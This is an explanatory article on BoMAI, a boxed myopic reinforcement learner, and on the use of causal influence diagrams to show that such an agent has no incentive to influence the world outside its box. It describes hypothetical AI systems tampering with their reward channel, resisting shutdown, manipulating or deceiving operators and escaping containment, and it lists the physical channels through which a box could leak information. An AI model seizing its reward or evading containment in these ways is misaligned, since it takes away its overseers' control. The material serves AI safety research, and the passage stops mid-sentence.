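# Can incentive analysis show that an unambitious AI agent has no reason to escape its box?

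## What is an unambitious agent, and why might other agents want to leave their box?

An unambitious agent is an artificial agent that correctly believes it has nothing to gain from influence over the outside world. The concept comes from AI safety research, where a persistent worry is that a very capable system might get out of the computer or room where its makers keep it and then act against human interests. The traditional precaution is a box, a bounded environment with as few outside connections as its builders can manage. But a box protects people only while it contains the agent, and a system cleverer than the builders might find a gap they missed. Designers might therefore try to leave the agent with no reason to escape, so that safety does not depend on containment alone.

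*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) argues that incentive analysis can show that an unambitious agent has no reason to escape its box. Its theoretical agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), works in a sealed room and counts only the reward it gets before the door opens. Part of the argument uses a causal influence diagram, a graph that shows what an agent has reason to influence. Here, an agent has a reason to do something if doing it would raise the total that its program maximises, which does not imply that the agent has feelings or desires.

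### Reinforcement learning and its horizon

BoMAI is a reinforcement learner, which means it is a program, or agent, that takes actions and receives observations and a numerical reward (for BoMAI, between 0 and 1). The agent has to learn from experience which actions bring high reward. Its policy is the rule by which it picks an action, given everything that has happened so far. A world-model is a hypothesis that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward, given the history of the interaction and the agent's next action. An agent can consider many world-models at once and shift its confidence among them as evidence comes in.

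Once the agent has settled on a world-model, planning is a search for the policy with the highest expected total reward. The total has to run over some stretch of time, the planning horizon, and a lot turns on how long that is. BoMAI's experience comes in episodes, fixed stretches of $m$ steps, after which the count of reward starts afresh. At step $j$ of episode $i$, the agent maximises the expected value of

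$$\sum_{j'=j}^{m-1} r_{(i,j')}$$

where $r_{(i,j')}$ is the reward at step $j'$ of that episode. Rewards from episode $i+1$ appear nowhere in the sum. An agent that plans only for the current step or episode is called myopic.

Myopia limits which rewards count for an agent, but not what it remembers or understands. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen stressed that a myopic agent can refine its world-model with data from every earlier episode while giving no weight to the next episode's reward. A myopic agent could therefore understand the outside world well.

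Reinforcement learning is attractive because it is general. In the 2019 paper's account, designers construct a reward signal that expresses their satisfaction, write an algorithm that learns to maximise it, and make sure that doing the task brings more reward than anything else the agent could do. If they manage all three, a good enough learner will do any task they choose to reward. Designers can easily meet the third condition for weak agents but may be unable to meet it for strong ones.

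### Why a capable agent might seize its reward

The general worry is older than BoMAI. Omohundro (2008) considered a robot built only to play chess and argued that, without special precautions, it would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody has to program these behaviours in, because the robot can't win games while it is switched off, and extra resources would help it win more. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a text on Omohundro's website, gives the examples of computing power, and money for chess books and tutors. Since much the same means serve almost any goal, agents with very different goals should converge on them. This is the instrumental convergence thesis, which Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter summarise as the claim that an agent with a goal is likely to pursue power, a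 position from which arbitrary goals are easier to reach.

The argument is sharper for a reinforcement learner, because the reward it maximises reaches it through a physical process. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) developed this argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, and Cohen explained it in the interview with a thought experiment. Suppose a magic box correctly displays how good the state of the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. Someone points a camera at the display, software reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward.

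After a while, two world-models fit the agent's whole history equally well: reward equals the number on the display, as its designers hope, or reward equals the number the camera sees. The agent can separate them with a simple experiment, such as holding a sheet of paper with a different number on it in front of the lens. The reward matches the number on the paper, which refutes the designers' model. No experiment could refute the camera model this way, since every reward the agent ever gets has come through the camera. From then on, the agent's best plan is to keep a high number in front of the lens for as long as possible, and people who might take the paper away or switch off the computer have become obstacles. This happens even though the designers specified the right goal and the magic box measured it correctly.

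In the interview Cohen broke the argument into six assumptions about a sufficiently advanced agent. Slightly paraphrased:

1. It forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so will seek information that is worth its cost.
3. It has no overwhelming initial bias towards the model its designers intended.
4. Experiments that tell the models apart are cheap, compared with the reward at stake.
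5. Its available actions are rich enough that some course of action would give it lasting control over its reward.
6. It would beat less capable agents, humans included, in a contest for that control, if winning is possible at all.

Cohen and Hutter concluded in an article for The Decoder that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner would likely be incompatible with humanity's survival. But any of the assumptions might fail, so the list also shows where a designer could intervene. Assumption 3 fails for a chess program because "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than one involving planet Earth and a computer that simulates a chessboard, so the agent would never test the second. Myopia weakens assumption 4, since an experiment uses up a larger share of the few rewards that count, and a sealed room weakens assumption 5.

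To illustrate how much the horizon matters, suppose honest work yields a reward of 0.8 per step, while seizing the reward process takes 1,000 steps with no reward and then yields 1 per step. Over a horizon of $T$ steps, honest work yields $0.8T$ and seizure yields $T - 1{,}000$, so seizure yields more only if $T$ is above 5,000. If the attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise ends in a shutdown with no reward, its expected reward is $p(T - 1{,}000)$. At $p = 0.9$, this exceeds $0.8T$ only if $T$ is above 9,000, and at $p = 0.8$ or less it never does. The default argument therefore applies to agents that plan far ahead and have good grounds to expect success.

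A short horizon does not guarantee safety. Cohen finds it hard to imagine an agent that maximises reward over the next hour taking over the world, but he warns that if the agent could break the clock that ends the hour, its period of reward would continue. The relevant estimate is therefore how long the agent would take to break the clock, which may be much less than the time it would need to take over the world.

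The purest case of the default argument is AIXI, an ideal reinforcement learner that Hutter defined mathematically. AIXI starts with every computable hypothesis about its environment, updates its confidence in each as observations arrive, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. One of its hypotheses is that reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. That hypothesis is true, so AIXI will probably become most confident in it. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) conclude in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, the journal version of the BoMAI paper, that if some policy would let AIXI take over the world and set its own reward to the maximum, AIXI would find and follow it.

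*Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that AIXI is uncomputable, so nobody can build it, and that it is defined as separate from its environment, with only actions and observations passing between them. A real machine is part of the world it acts on and has limited computing time. AIXI is therefore good evidence about what unlimited reward maximisation recommends, but much weaker evidence about what any particular machine will do.

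### Does a trained agent pursue reward at all?

The interviewer raised a serious objection to this with Cohen, which goes back to the researcher Alex Turner's essay "Reward is not the optimization target". The training process uses reward to select among policies, but the resulting agent need not represent reward or aim at it. The interviewer compared this to dog breeding, where someone who always breeds from the dog that does a trick best will get dogs that do the trick, without any dog learning that a selection process exists. Evolution looks like a precedent, since it selected humans for reproductive success, yet few people plan to maximise their number of descendants.

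Cohen had two replies. First, he imagined an agent that faces one unfamiliar video game after another. To do well, it has to work out what counts as success in each game, so it must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. That observation arrives through a physical channel, which the agent can tamper with. Second, he called evolution a slow and rather dumb optimiser that learns only from lives people have actually lived, and it has had no time to adapt humans to a world with sperm banks. A reinforcement learning algorithm with a model of the world can test a policy against situations that have never occurred, so it should be much faster at weeding out policies that neglect reward.

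The first reply seems right but incomplete. A human player who cares about winning fairly also reads the score to learn how the game works, and has no interest in tampering with the scoreboard. An agent could likewise use reward as evidence while aiming at something else. Cohen answers that it would take "pretty tremendous evidence" for an agent to beat every human at maximising reward without trying to. This is a judgement about likelihood, so it can't settle the question for trained systems.

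The objection is much weaker against AIXI and BoMAI, which are explicitly defined to pick the policy with the highest expected reward. A proof about BoMAI can therefore assume that the agent seeks reward, but anyone applying the result to trained systems would have to justify that assumption.

### Taking away the reason

If the default argument is even roughly right, there are two ways to keep an agent in its box. Its designers can remove the opportunity to leave, with thick walls, no network connection and guards, or they can remove the reason to leave. An agent that only lacks the opportunity would still gain from getting out, so it would use whatever ability it has to look for a weak spot. Removing the reason, if it works, means the agent has no incentive to look for one.

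Both ideas appear in the literature on oracle AI. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits the term to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) defined an oracle as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions, and found that even such a narrow system would be hard to control. They discussed, among other methods, physical security, which removes opportunity, and utility indifference, which means designing a system's goal so that it does equally well whether or not some event happens.

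Restricting an AI to answering questions does not by itself remove its reason to seek influence. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017) warned in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* that most oracles would be motivated to gain more control over the world. An oracle can gain that control through its answers if the person who reads them is free to leave and act on them. Cohen similarly objected that in the classic boxing thought experiment, where an AI inside the box talks to someone outside, the conversation is itself a massive hole in the box.

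BoMAI grew out of this line of work. In the discussion below *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, the 2019 forum post that presented the design, Cohen recalled that he had first tried to build an oracle. Its reward would have depended on how well its answers helped a person with a randomly chosen prediction task. He realized that he needed a box, and then that the same setup would work just as well for an ordinary reinforcement learner. BoMAI combines the two approaches. The operator who reads the output and gives the reward is shut in with the agent, and rewards stop counting before the operator can leave. The box therefore has to hold only until the episode's rewards are in, because the agent gains nothing from any influence it has later.

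Cohen first called such an agent "benign". Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI alignment, objected that the word fitted neither ordinary usage nor an earlier technical definition, since the agent would hack the operator's mind to get maximum reward if it could. Cohen answered that he had defined benign as having no instrumental goals in the outside world, and that the intuition behind the word was "not existentially dangerous". Dai replied that even this claimed too much, because a manipulated operator might leave the room with a harmful and very persuasive idea that the agent had never optimised for. In the same exchange, they arrived at "unambitious" as the best available substitute.

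Cohen adopted it and awarded Dai a $20 prize for the objection. In a note dated 30 May 2019, he wrote that he still suspected the agent was benign for its whole lifetime, but that he had formally shown only that it was "asymptotically" unambitious, meaning in the limit of many episodes. The papers still use "benign" as a technical term for a kind of world-model.

Cohen and colleagues settled on a narrow definition. They call an act instrumentally useful if it could enable the agent to attain its goal, and they call an agent unambitious when affecting the outside world in any particular way is not instrumentally useful for maximising the current episode's reward. The words "in any particular way" are needed because the agent will affect the outside world regardless. Its purpose is to send the operator out with something useful, such as a new idea for a cancer drug. The definition rules out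 a preference for one such outside effect over another, but it still allows the agent to flatter or deceive the operator inside the room, which may earn a high reward.

Cohen and colleagues also distinguish the agent's situation from its beliefs. If outside influence is in fact useless to the agent, they say the setup makes it "properly unambitious". To be actually unambitious, the agent must also believe that outside influence is useless. An agent in a perfectly sealed room would still plan to bring about outside events if its world-model wrongly predicted that they could raise its reward.

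## How does a causal influence diagram show what an agent has reason to influence?

Intuition is a poor guide to whether an agent is unambitious, because a capable agent may find a use for something its designers thought irrelevant. A causal influence diagram lets us check by tracing chains of cause and effect. If no chain leads from the agent's decision, through some variable, to the quantity the agent maximises, the agent has nothing to gain by influencing that variable. The diagram must be accurate, but the check requires no knowledge of how the agent works inside.

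### The diagram and the model behind it

Decision analysts developed influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead used them to predict how a system trained to maximise an objective will behave. A causal influence diagram is a directed acyclic graph, which is a set of nodes connected by arrows, where following the arrows never leads back to the starting node. Each node is a variable, and each arrow represents the direct causal influence of one variable on another.

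The agent sets the value of a decision node. Each utility node holds a number, and the agent tries to maximise the expected sum of these numbers. Utility nodes have no arrows out of them. The remaining variables are structure nodes. An arrow from a variable into a decision node is an information link, which means the agent knows the variable's value when it decides.

Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in an Alignment Forum post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, use the example of Mr Jones, who decides whether to water his lawn. The sprinkler is his decision node. The weather affects both the grass and the weather forecast, and the sprinkler affects the grass. Jones reads the forecast and notices whether the newspaper has arrived, so both have information links to the sprinkler. The remaining node is a utility node, which represents Jones's satisfaction and has an arrow from the grass.

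The diagram leaves open how strong each influence is, and even whether water helps the grass or kills it. A structural causal influence model supplies these details. Formally it is a tuple

$$\mathcal{M} = \langle \mathcal{G}, \mathcal{E}, \mathbf{F}, P \rangle$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ is the diagram. $\mathcal{E}$ contains one random "exogenous" variable per node, which stands for everything relevant that the diagram omits. $\mathbf{F}$ contains a function for every node except the decision. The function computes the node's value from its parents (the nodes with arrows into it) and its exogenous variable. $P$ gives the probabilities of the exogenous variables, which have to be independent of one another. All the chance in the model is in these exogenous variables, so once they have their values and the agent has decided, everything else follows.

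The decision has no function of its own because the agent's policy determines how it is made. A policy $\pi$ is optimal if no other policy gives a higher expected utility $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}]$, where $\mathcal{U}$ is the sum of the utility nodes. A single diagram is compatible with many models, since the functions and probabilities can change while the arrows stay the same.

Here is a small model, adapted from one in Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, a doctoral thesis by one of the theory's developers. The weather is dry with probability 0.9 and wet with probability 0.1. In dry weather the grass is healthy only if Jones waters it, and in wet weather only if he doesn't. Healthy grass is worth 1 to him, unhealthy grass is worth 0, and the water costs 0.2. Write $S = 1$ if he waters and $H = 1$ if the grass is healthy. His utility is then

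$$U = H - 0.2\,S$$

so the diagram also needs an arrow straight from the sprinkler to the utility node. Suppose there is no forecast and Jones has to decide blind. Watering gives an expected utility of $0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$ and not watering gives 0.1, so he waters.

### Knowing a variable, setting it and influencing it

A variable has value of information if the agent could do better by observing it before deciding. The value is how much the best achievable expected utility rises when an information link is added from the variable to the decision. If Jones knew the weather, he would water on dry days for a utility of 0.8 and save the water on wet days for a utility of 1. His expected utility would be $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.82$, so the value of information of the weather is 0.12. The definition excludes variables downstream of the decision, because a link from one of them back to the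 decision would create a loop.

The graphical criterion for value of information uses a standard test called d-separation, which determines whether information can pass between two nodes, given what the agent already knows. Information can travel against an arrow as well as along it, since wet ground is evidence of rain. Three patterns matter:

- In a chain $A \to B \to C$, information passes from $A$ to $C$ until someone learns $B$.
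- In a fork $A \leftarrow B \to C$, the same holds.
- In a collider $A \to B \leftarrow C$, information passes only if someone learns $B$ or something downstream of $B$.

A diagram allows a variable $X$ to have value of information exactly when an open path connects $X$ to some utility node downstream of the decision, given the decision and the agent's other observations. In symbols, with $\mathbf{U}_D$ for those utility nodes and $\mathbf{Pa}_D$ for the observations after the extra link from $X$ is in place, the condition is

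$$X \not\perp \mathbf{U}_D \mid (\mathbf{Pa}_D \cup \{D\}) \setminus \{X\}$$

The forecast passes this test because the weather, which Jones has not observed directly, affects both the forecast and the grass. The newspaper fails because its only connection to the grass runs through the sprinkler decision, which Jones already knows.

Value of control concerns what the agent would gain if it could set a variable, whether or not it really can. Formally, the agent may replace the variable's function with any function $g^X$ of the same inputs, and $X$ has positive value of control if

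$$\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}] \;<\; \max_{\pi,\, g^X}\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}_{g^X}]$$

where the subscript on $\mathcal{U}$ marks the utility after the replacement. If Jones could make the grass healthy by decree, he would leave the sprinkler off and get a utility of 1, which is 0.3 more than he gets now. Control of the weather is also worth 0.3, since he could make it wet every day.

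The graphical criterion for this incentive is a directed path from $X$ to a utility node, meaning one that follows every arrow forwards. The path can't use information links from observations that failed the d-separation test, because an optimal policy can ignore those observations. Arrows lead from the newspaper to the sprinkler and on to the grass, but the first arrow is one of these excluded links, so controlling the newspaper has no value. Controlling the forecast can have value, because a more accurate forecast would help Jones decide.

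An agent can have reason to observe something without having reason to influence it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that recommends a calorie intake to improve someone's fitness. The system would gain by observing whether the person's gym clothes are dirty, because dirty clothes are evidence of exercise. But it would gain nothing by controlling this, because dirtying the clothes doesn't make the person fitter.

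Neither concept is a good guide to what an agent will try to influence. Jones would profit from controlling the weather, but nothing he does with a sprinkler changes it. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) makes the same criticism using a chess program, which would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation even if it had no way to cause this. To predict behaviour, a concept has to account for both what an agent would find useful and what it can affect.

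In a causal influence diagram, the variables an agent has reason to influence are those with an instrumental control incentive, the technical counterpart of the instrumental goals in Omohundro's argument. We can picture the agent as having two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through the variable $X$, and the other has all the decision's remaining effects. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if changing the first copy would change the agent's expected utility.

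In the mathematics, a nested counterfactual plays the part of the two copies. Let $X_d$ be the value that $X$ would take if the agent made the decision $d$, and let $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ be the utility if $X$ took that value while the agent in fact followed its usual policy. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$, in a situation where the agent has observed $\mathbf{pa}_D$, if under every optimal policy $\pi^*$ at least one alternative decision $d$ gives a nonzero value for the expected difference

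$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,\mathcal{U} - \mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}_D\,]$$

Suppose the agent follows its best policy, but $X$ behaves as though the agent had chosen differently. If this changes the agent's expected utility, then its influence over $X$ matters to it.

Jones's optimal policy is to water, with an expected utility of 0.7. Suppose the grass responds as if he had left the sprinkler off, but he still pays for the water. The grass is then healthy with probability 0.1, so his expected utility in this nested counterfactual is $0.1 - 0.2 = -0.1$. This differs from 0.7, so he has an instrumental control incentive on the grass. The weather stays the same whichever decision he makes, so its nested counterfactual is still 0.7, and he has no instrumental control incentive on the weather.

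The graphical criterion is very simple. A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if it contains a directed path

$$D \dashrightarrow X \dashrightarrow U$$

from the decision, through $X$, to a utility node. Each dashed arrow may stand for several arrows in a row.

### Deleting an arrow

The path through the grass has two arrows, and removing either one breaks it. Suppose Jones has sold the house but still pays the water bill. The grass no longer affects his utility, which becomes $U = -0.2\,S$, and his best choice is to leave the sprinkler off. Alternatively, suppose he still owns the house but the sprinkler's pipe has burst and the water runs straight into a drain. The grass is now healthy only in wet weather, whatever he does. Here are the results:

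| Diagram | Best choice | Expected utility | Expected utility if the grass responds to the other choice | Value of control over the grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Water | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| No arrow from grass to utility | Don't water | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No arrow from sprinkler to grass | Don't water | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The incentive disappears in both altered diagrams, but the last column shows a difference that matters for boxing an AI. After the sale, Jones has no use for healthy grass, so he would not try to influence it even if he could. With a burst pipe, he would gain 0.9 from controlling the grass and would use any new means of doing so. The sale matches the approach to containment that removes the reason, and the burst pipe matches the one that removes the opportunity. The absence of an instrumental control incentive does not show which approach a design relies on, so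 one also has to look at the value of control.

Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle, which Everitt and colleagues analysed in 2019, uses both kinds of deletion. An ordinary question-answering system that gets reward for correct predictions has a path from its answer, through the state of the world, to its reward, so it could gain reward by making a self-fulfilling prophecy. Armstrong's design flips a coin after each question and breaks this path whichever way the coin lands. On heads, people read the answer but the reward is always 0, so no arrow runs from the world to the reward. On tails, nobody reads the answer and a machine later scores it against what happened, so no arrow runs from the answer to the world.

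Designers can also cut an arrow by changing what a system maximises. Everitt and colleagues considered an algorithm that picks posts to show a user and is rewarded for clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence later clicks, so the algorithm may gain by stirring up strong emotions if an emotional user is easier to predict. They propose rewarding the algorithm for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original opinions. The posts still change the user's opinions, but the algorithm gains nothing from the change. This works only if the model correctly predicts what the original user would click on. If its training data contain the effects of earlier posts, some of the incentive may return.

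### What a missing path proves

A graphical criterion is sound if no model compatible with the diagram has an incentive that the criterion rules out. It is complete if it rules out every incentive that no compatible model has. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2021 that all three criteria are sound and complete for diagrams with a single decision. Problems with several decisions or agents need further theory.

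The soundness proof for instrumental control incentives supposes that there is no directed path from the decision through $X$ to utility. Then either the decision does not lead to $X$, or $X$ does not lead to any utility node. If the decision does not lead to $X$, changing the decision does not change $X$, so $X_d = X$. If $X$ does not lead to utility, changing the value of $X$ does not change utility. Either way, $\mathcal{U}_{X_d} = \mathcal{U}$ for every possible value of the exogenous variables, so the expected difference in the definition is zero.

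This proof doesn't depend on the numbers, and the equality holds for every policy, optimal or not. Intelligence therefore doesn't help an agent get round the result, as long as the diagram is right. Optimality matters only when we infer behaviour from incentives, because an agent that chooses badly may influence $X$ even when it gains nothing by doing so.

To establish completeness, the proof has to show that whenever the path exists, at least one compatible model has the incentive. Carey constructs a model in which the decision is 0 or 1, each variable on the path copies the one before it, and all other variables are fixed at 0. The utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal choice is 1. If $X$ behaves as though the agent had chosen 0, the rest of the path copies that 0, and the utility falls from 1 to 0.

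This is a much weaker result than the one for a missing path. A path shows that some choice of functions and probabilities yields the incentive, but the real ones may not. Suppose the weather in Jones's town is dry on half the days and wet on the other half. The grass is then healthy half the time whether he waters or not, so he saves the water and expects a utility of 0.5. If the grass responded as though he had watered, he would still expect 0.5. He therefore has no instrumental control incentive on the grass, even though the path from sprinkler to grass to utility is intact. An accurate forecast would restore the incentive, since he could then match his decision to the weather.

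The criterion gives a different kind of false alarm for the counterfactual oracle. If the heads and tails cases are drawn in a single diagram, with the coin as an extra node, the path from answer to world to reward reappears. But the two arrows on that path are never active for the same coin result, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the world through its answer. The criterion can't account for this because the arrows in an ordinary diagram are the same however the coin lands. Everitt and colleagues avoided the problem by drawing a separate diagram for each case.

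Knowing how common such false alarms are would help. A related theorem for d-separation shows that when a graph allows two variables to be dependent, they are dependent in almost all compatible models. In 2019 Everitt and colleagues thought the theorem could likely be adapted to incentives, but five years later Carey listed this as still to be established. The asymmetry is fairly convenient for safety, because an analyst who treats every path as a danger will sometimes worry needlessly but will not miss an incentive that a correct diagram permits.

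The criteria give only a yes or no answer and don't measure how strong an incentive is. Even when an agent has an incentive under the formal definition, it may not act on it. Suppose using water lowered Jones's utility by 0.9 instead of 0.2. His expected utility would be 0 if he watered the grass and 0.1 if he didn't, so he would leave it alone. But if the grass responded as though he had watered it, without his using any water, his expected utility would rise to 0.9. He therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the grass but doesn't water it, because the water would lower his utility by more than the grass's response would raise it. A way of watering that lowered his utility less could change his decision, so it still seems right to count this as an incentive.

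Using the results to predict behaviour also requires treating the system as maximising its utility node. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, accept that this utility can be "a kind of fiction". After training, a system may run a fixed policy and receive no reward. In their view, the diagram is still useful if the system acts as though it were maximising the reward it had during training. Whether it does so is an empirical question, and is the same issue Turner raised about whether trained agents pursue reward.

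### Why the arrows have to be causal

A designer cannot infer incentives from statistics about how the variables occur together without making causal assumptions. An example with figures from Carey's thesis shows why. Suppose a survey finds that 45% of lawns have a running sprinkler and healthy grass, 45% have neither, 5% have only a running sprinkler and 5% have only healthy grass. Of the lawns with a running sprinkler, 90% have healthy grass.

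These figures fit a world in which sprinklers make grass healthy, but they fit equally well a world in which people run sprinklers mainly on lawns that are already healthy and the water has no effect. Turning on a sprinkler raises the chance of healthy grass to 90% in the first world but leaves it at 50% in the second, so an agent that wants healthy grass has a reason to use the sprinkler only in the first. No amount of survey data of this kind would show which world the agent is in.

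Miller and co-authors (2019) generalised this point. Carey and colleagues summarise the result as an argument that nobody can infer incentives without causal assumptions. Everitt and colleagues are more cautious in their forum post. They say that some incentives can only be inferred from a causal model, and they leave it to future work to establish which others are like this. The cautious version is enough here, because the survey example shows that the agent's reasons can differ even when the statistics are identical.

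The instrumental control incentive requires even more than cause and effect, because its nested counterfactual combines two incompatible worlds, one where Jones waters the grass and pays for it and one where the grass grows as though he hadn't watered it. No experiment can observe both at once. Carey notes that critics object to such "cross-world" quantities because identifying them takes assumptions that experiments can't test even in principle. This makes it difficult to measure the size of an incentive. The problem is less serious for ruling one out, since a missing path makes the expected difference zero without any estimation.

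### From intervention incentives to impact incentives

The names of these concepts have changed several times, so the early papers are confusing. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues called value of information an "observation incentive" and value of control an "intervention incentive". They rejected the term "control incentive" because they thought it should apply only to variables the agent can influence. But they suggested that an intervention incentive on a variable downstream of the decision is a sign that the agent may try to control that variable as an instrumental goal.

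The following year Carey and colleagues defined this narrower idea separately and called it a "control incentive", the name that had been rejected earlier. When the two groups merged their preprints into the 2021 paper, the intervention incentive became value of control, and the control incentive became the instrumental control incentive. The test on the diagram changed little, because an intervention incentive that was also actionable, meaning that the decision can influence the variable, already required a directed path from decision to variable to utility. The BoMAI paper first appeared in 2019, before the current names, but the current test applies to its diagram without alteration.

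Later work has kept the 2021 terms. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) uses the instrumental control incentive to formalise which variables an agent "wants" to influence. Carey's thesis extends the definition from single variables to sets and compares it with intent. Roughly, an agent intends to influence a variable if that influence is part of why it prefers its policy to some alternative. Intent has the same graphical criterion as the instrumental control incentive, but one applies it to a model of the agent's beliefs, which may not match the world.

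The thesis also introduces impact incentives, for effects that an agent has no use for. Pick a baseline policy $\pi'$, such as doing nothing, and a measure $\delta$ of how far apart two values of a variable $W$ are. There is an impact incentive on $W$ if every optimal policy $\pi$ moves it by more than some threshold $c$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,\delta(W^{\pi}, W^{\pi'})\,] > c$$

Suppose Jones's sprinkler also soaks his neighbour's fence, and he doesn't care about the fence. No arrow leads from the fence to his utility, so he has no instrumental control incentive on it. But his only optimal policy is to water, which wets the fence every time, so there is an impact incentive on the fence compared with a baseline of leaving the sprinkler off.

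The graphical criterion for an impact incentive is that the variable and some utility node are both downstream of the decision, though not necessarily on the same path. (The printed definition restricts $W$ to variables that are not downstream of the decision, which must be a mistake, since the theorem requires the opposite.) Any variable that could have an instrumental control incentive therefore meets this criterion, as do many that could not.

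A penalty for wetting the fence, intended to prevent such side effects, adds an arrow from the fence to Jones's utility. This completes a path from his decision through the fence to his utility. As Carey points out, the agent then has an instrumental control incentive on the variable that the penalty was meant to protect, and will try to keep it close to its baseline value.

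## How is BoMAI built, and why does its diagram show no reason to escape?

BoMAI runs in a room designed to remove one path from the agent's causal influence diagram, the path from its actions, through the outside world, to the rewards it is maximising. Removing this path depends mainly on the room and a rule about its door, while the learning algorithm is meant to make the agent good at earning reward.

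### The room and the door

BoMAI runs on a computer in a room with one door, and a human operator sits in the room with it. At each step, the agent's action is a text string of limited length, which appears on a screen. The operator reads it and types a reply, also of limited length, along with a reward between 0 and 1. The reply is the agent's observation. The computer has no connection to the outside world, and its operating system is formally verified, meaning there is a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification.

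The operator can press a button at any time to open the door, but the episode ends before the door opens. For each remaining step, the agent receives a reward of 0 and an empty observation. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, and the door then locks again. A time limit stops an episode from lasting forever.

Cohen and colleagues put a human operator in the room to give rewards, rather than as a safety measure, because nobody knows how to program a reward for some tasks, such as constructing good arguments or proposing a promising research agenda. A machine could give the reward for simpler tasks. In the discussion below *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen imagined an automated system that reads the agent's text as an amino acid sequence, makes that protein, measures some feature of the protein's behaviour and bases the reward on the measurement.

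Any fixed reward for the steps after the button is pressed would make the episode's total independent of what happens outside. But if those steps each gave a reward of 0.9 and honest work gave 0.8, the agent would do best by getting the operator to leave at once. BoMAI uses 0, the lowest possible reward, so the agent never gains by ending the episode early.

Wei Dai pointed out a drawback of this rule in the same discussion. Suppose an operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, the agent does better by answering no, because an operator who hears yes will leave, and the remaining rewards will be 0. Dai later suggested letting the operator enter a single total reward at any point in the episode, which would remove the incentive to keep them in the room as long as possible. Cohen agreed that a single reward that ends the episode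 would also work.

### How the walls keep information in

Another commenter noted that designers can't simply assume that no information leaves while the door is shut. They have to build a room that meets this requirement, even if the agent has already won the operator over. Cohen replied with a physical design, which Cohen and colleagues developed in an appendix to the paper. They describe it as elaborate but well within the budget of a nation or a large company. From the inside outwards, it consists of:

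1. a glass box, which contains only the operator and some clothes;
2. a near-vacuum;
3. a concrete box, with the computer in its inner wall, so that the operator can see the screen but can't reach the hardware;
4. a second near-vacuum;
5. a second concrete box inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks electromagnetic waves.

The operator types by blocking laser beams that shine through the glass. Blocking one particular beam ends the episode, fills the vacuums with air and unlocks the airtight doors. Sensors monitor the pressure in both vacuums. If it rises while the doors are locked, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure, with the operator inside. Cohen and colleagues consider the operator's occupational risk much smaller than a coal miner's or an astronaut's.

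The design depends on three physical assumptions. The first is that information can travel only by waves in matter, packets of matter, light or gravitational waves. The other two are that the operator can't start a nuclear reaction using only their body and clothes, and can't control the emission of any particles with mass that pass through glass.

Vibration is the hardest channel to close, because the glass box needs at least one solid support unless the apparatus is in orbit. The second assumption limits how much energy the operator can put into a signal. Very low frequencies carry too little information in the time available, and very high ones need more energy than a human body can supply, so the support only has to block a finite band. Its inner part would damp vibrations in that band, and its outer part would add enough random noise to mask any that got through.

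The remaining channels mostly matter little in practice. The operator could in principle send a message by moving around to block neutrinos, but a human body blocks only about one every few years. Muons, another kind of particle, also pass through concrete, but lead on the outer wall would stop them. Gravitational waves from a moving person are far too weak to detect with any known material.

Even if all of this works, it only limits how many bits can leave during an episode, though the builders can make that limit small. A missing arrow in a causal diagram means no influence at all, so the diagram slightly idealises the room.

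### Choosing actions and calling the mentor

BoMAI starts with a large collection of world-models and gives each one, $\nu$, a prior weight $w(\nu)$. It updates these weights by Bayes' rule. If $h$ is the history so far and $\nu(h)$ is the probability that $\nu$ gives to the observations and rewards in it, given the actions taken, the new weight is

$$w(\nu \mid h) = \frac{w(\nu)\,\nu(h)}{\sum_{\nu'} w(\nu')\,\nu'(h)}$$

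At the start of episode $i$, BoMAI picks the world-model with the highest weight, $\hat\nu^{(i)}$. It then finds a policy, $\pi^*$, that maximises the expected reward for the episode according to that model alone.

BoMAI plans with a single model at a time, whereas AIXI averages over all its hypotheses. What BoMAI tries to do in an episode therefore depends entirely on which model ranks highest.

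An agent that always followed its current best model might never discover that another policy was better, so BoMAI sometimes explores. It explores for a whole episode at a time, asking a human mentor which action to take at every step. The agent doesn't know the mentor's policy, $\pi^h$, so it keeps a second set of weighted hypotheses about it.

The agent is more likely to call the mentor when it expects to learn more. It measures this by the expected information gain, which is how far an episode under the mentor should shift its weights, on average:

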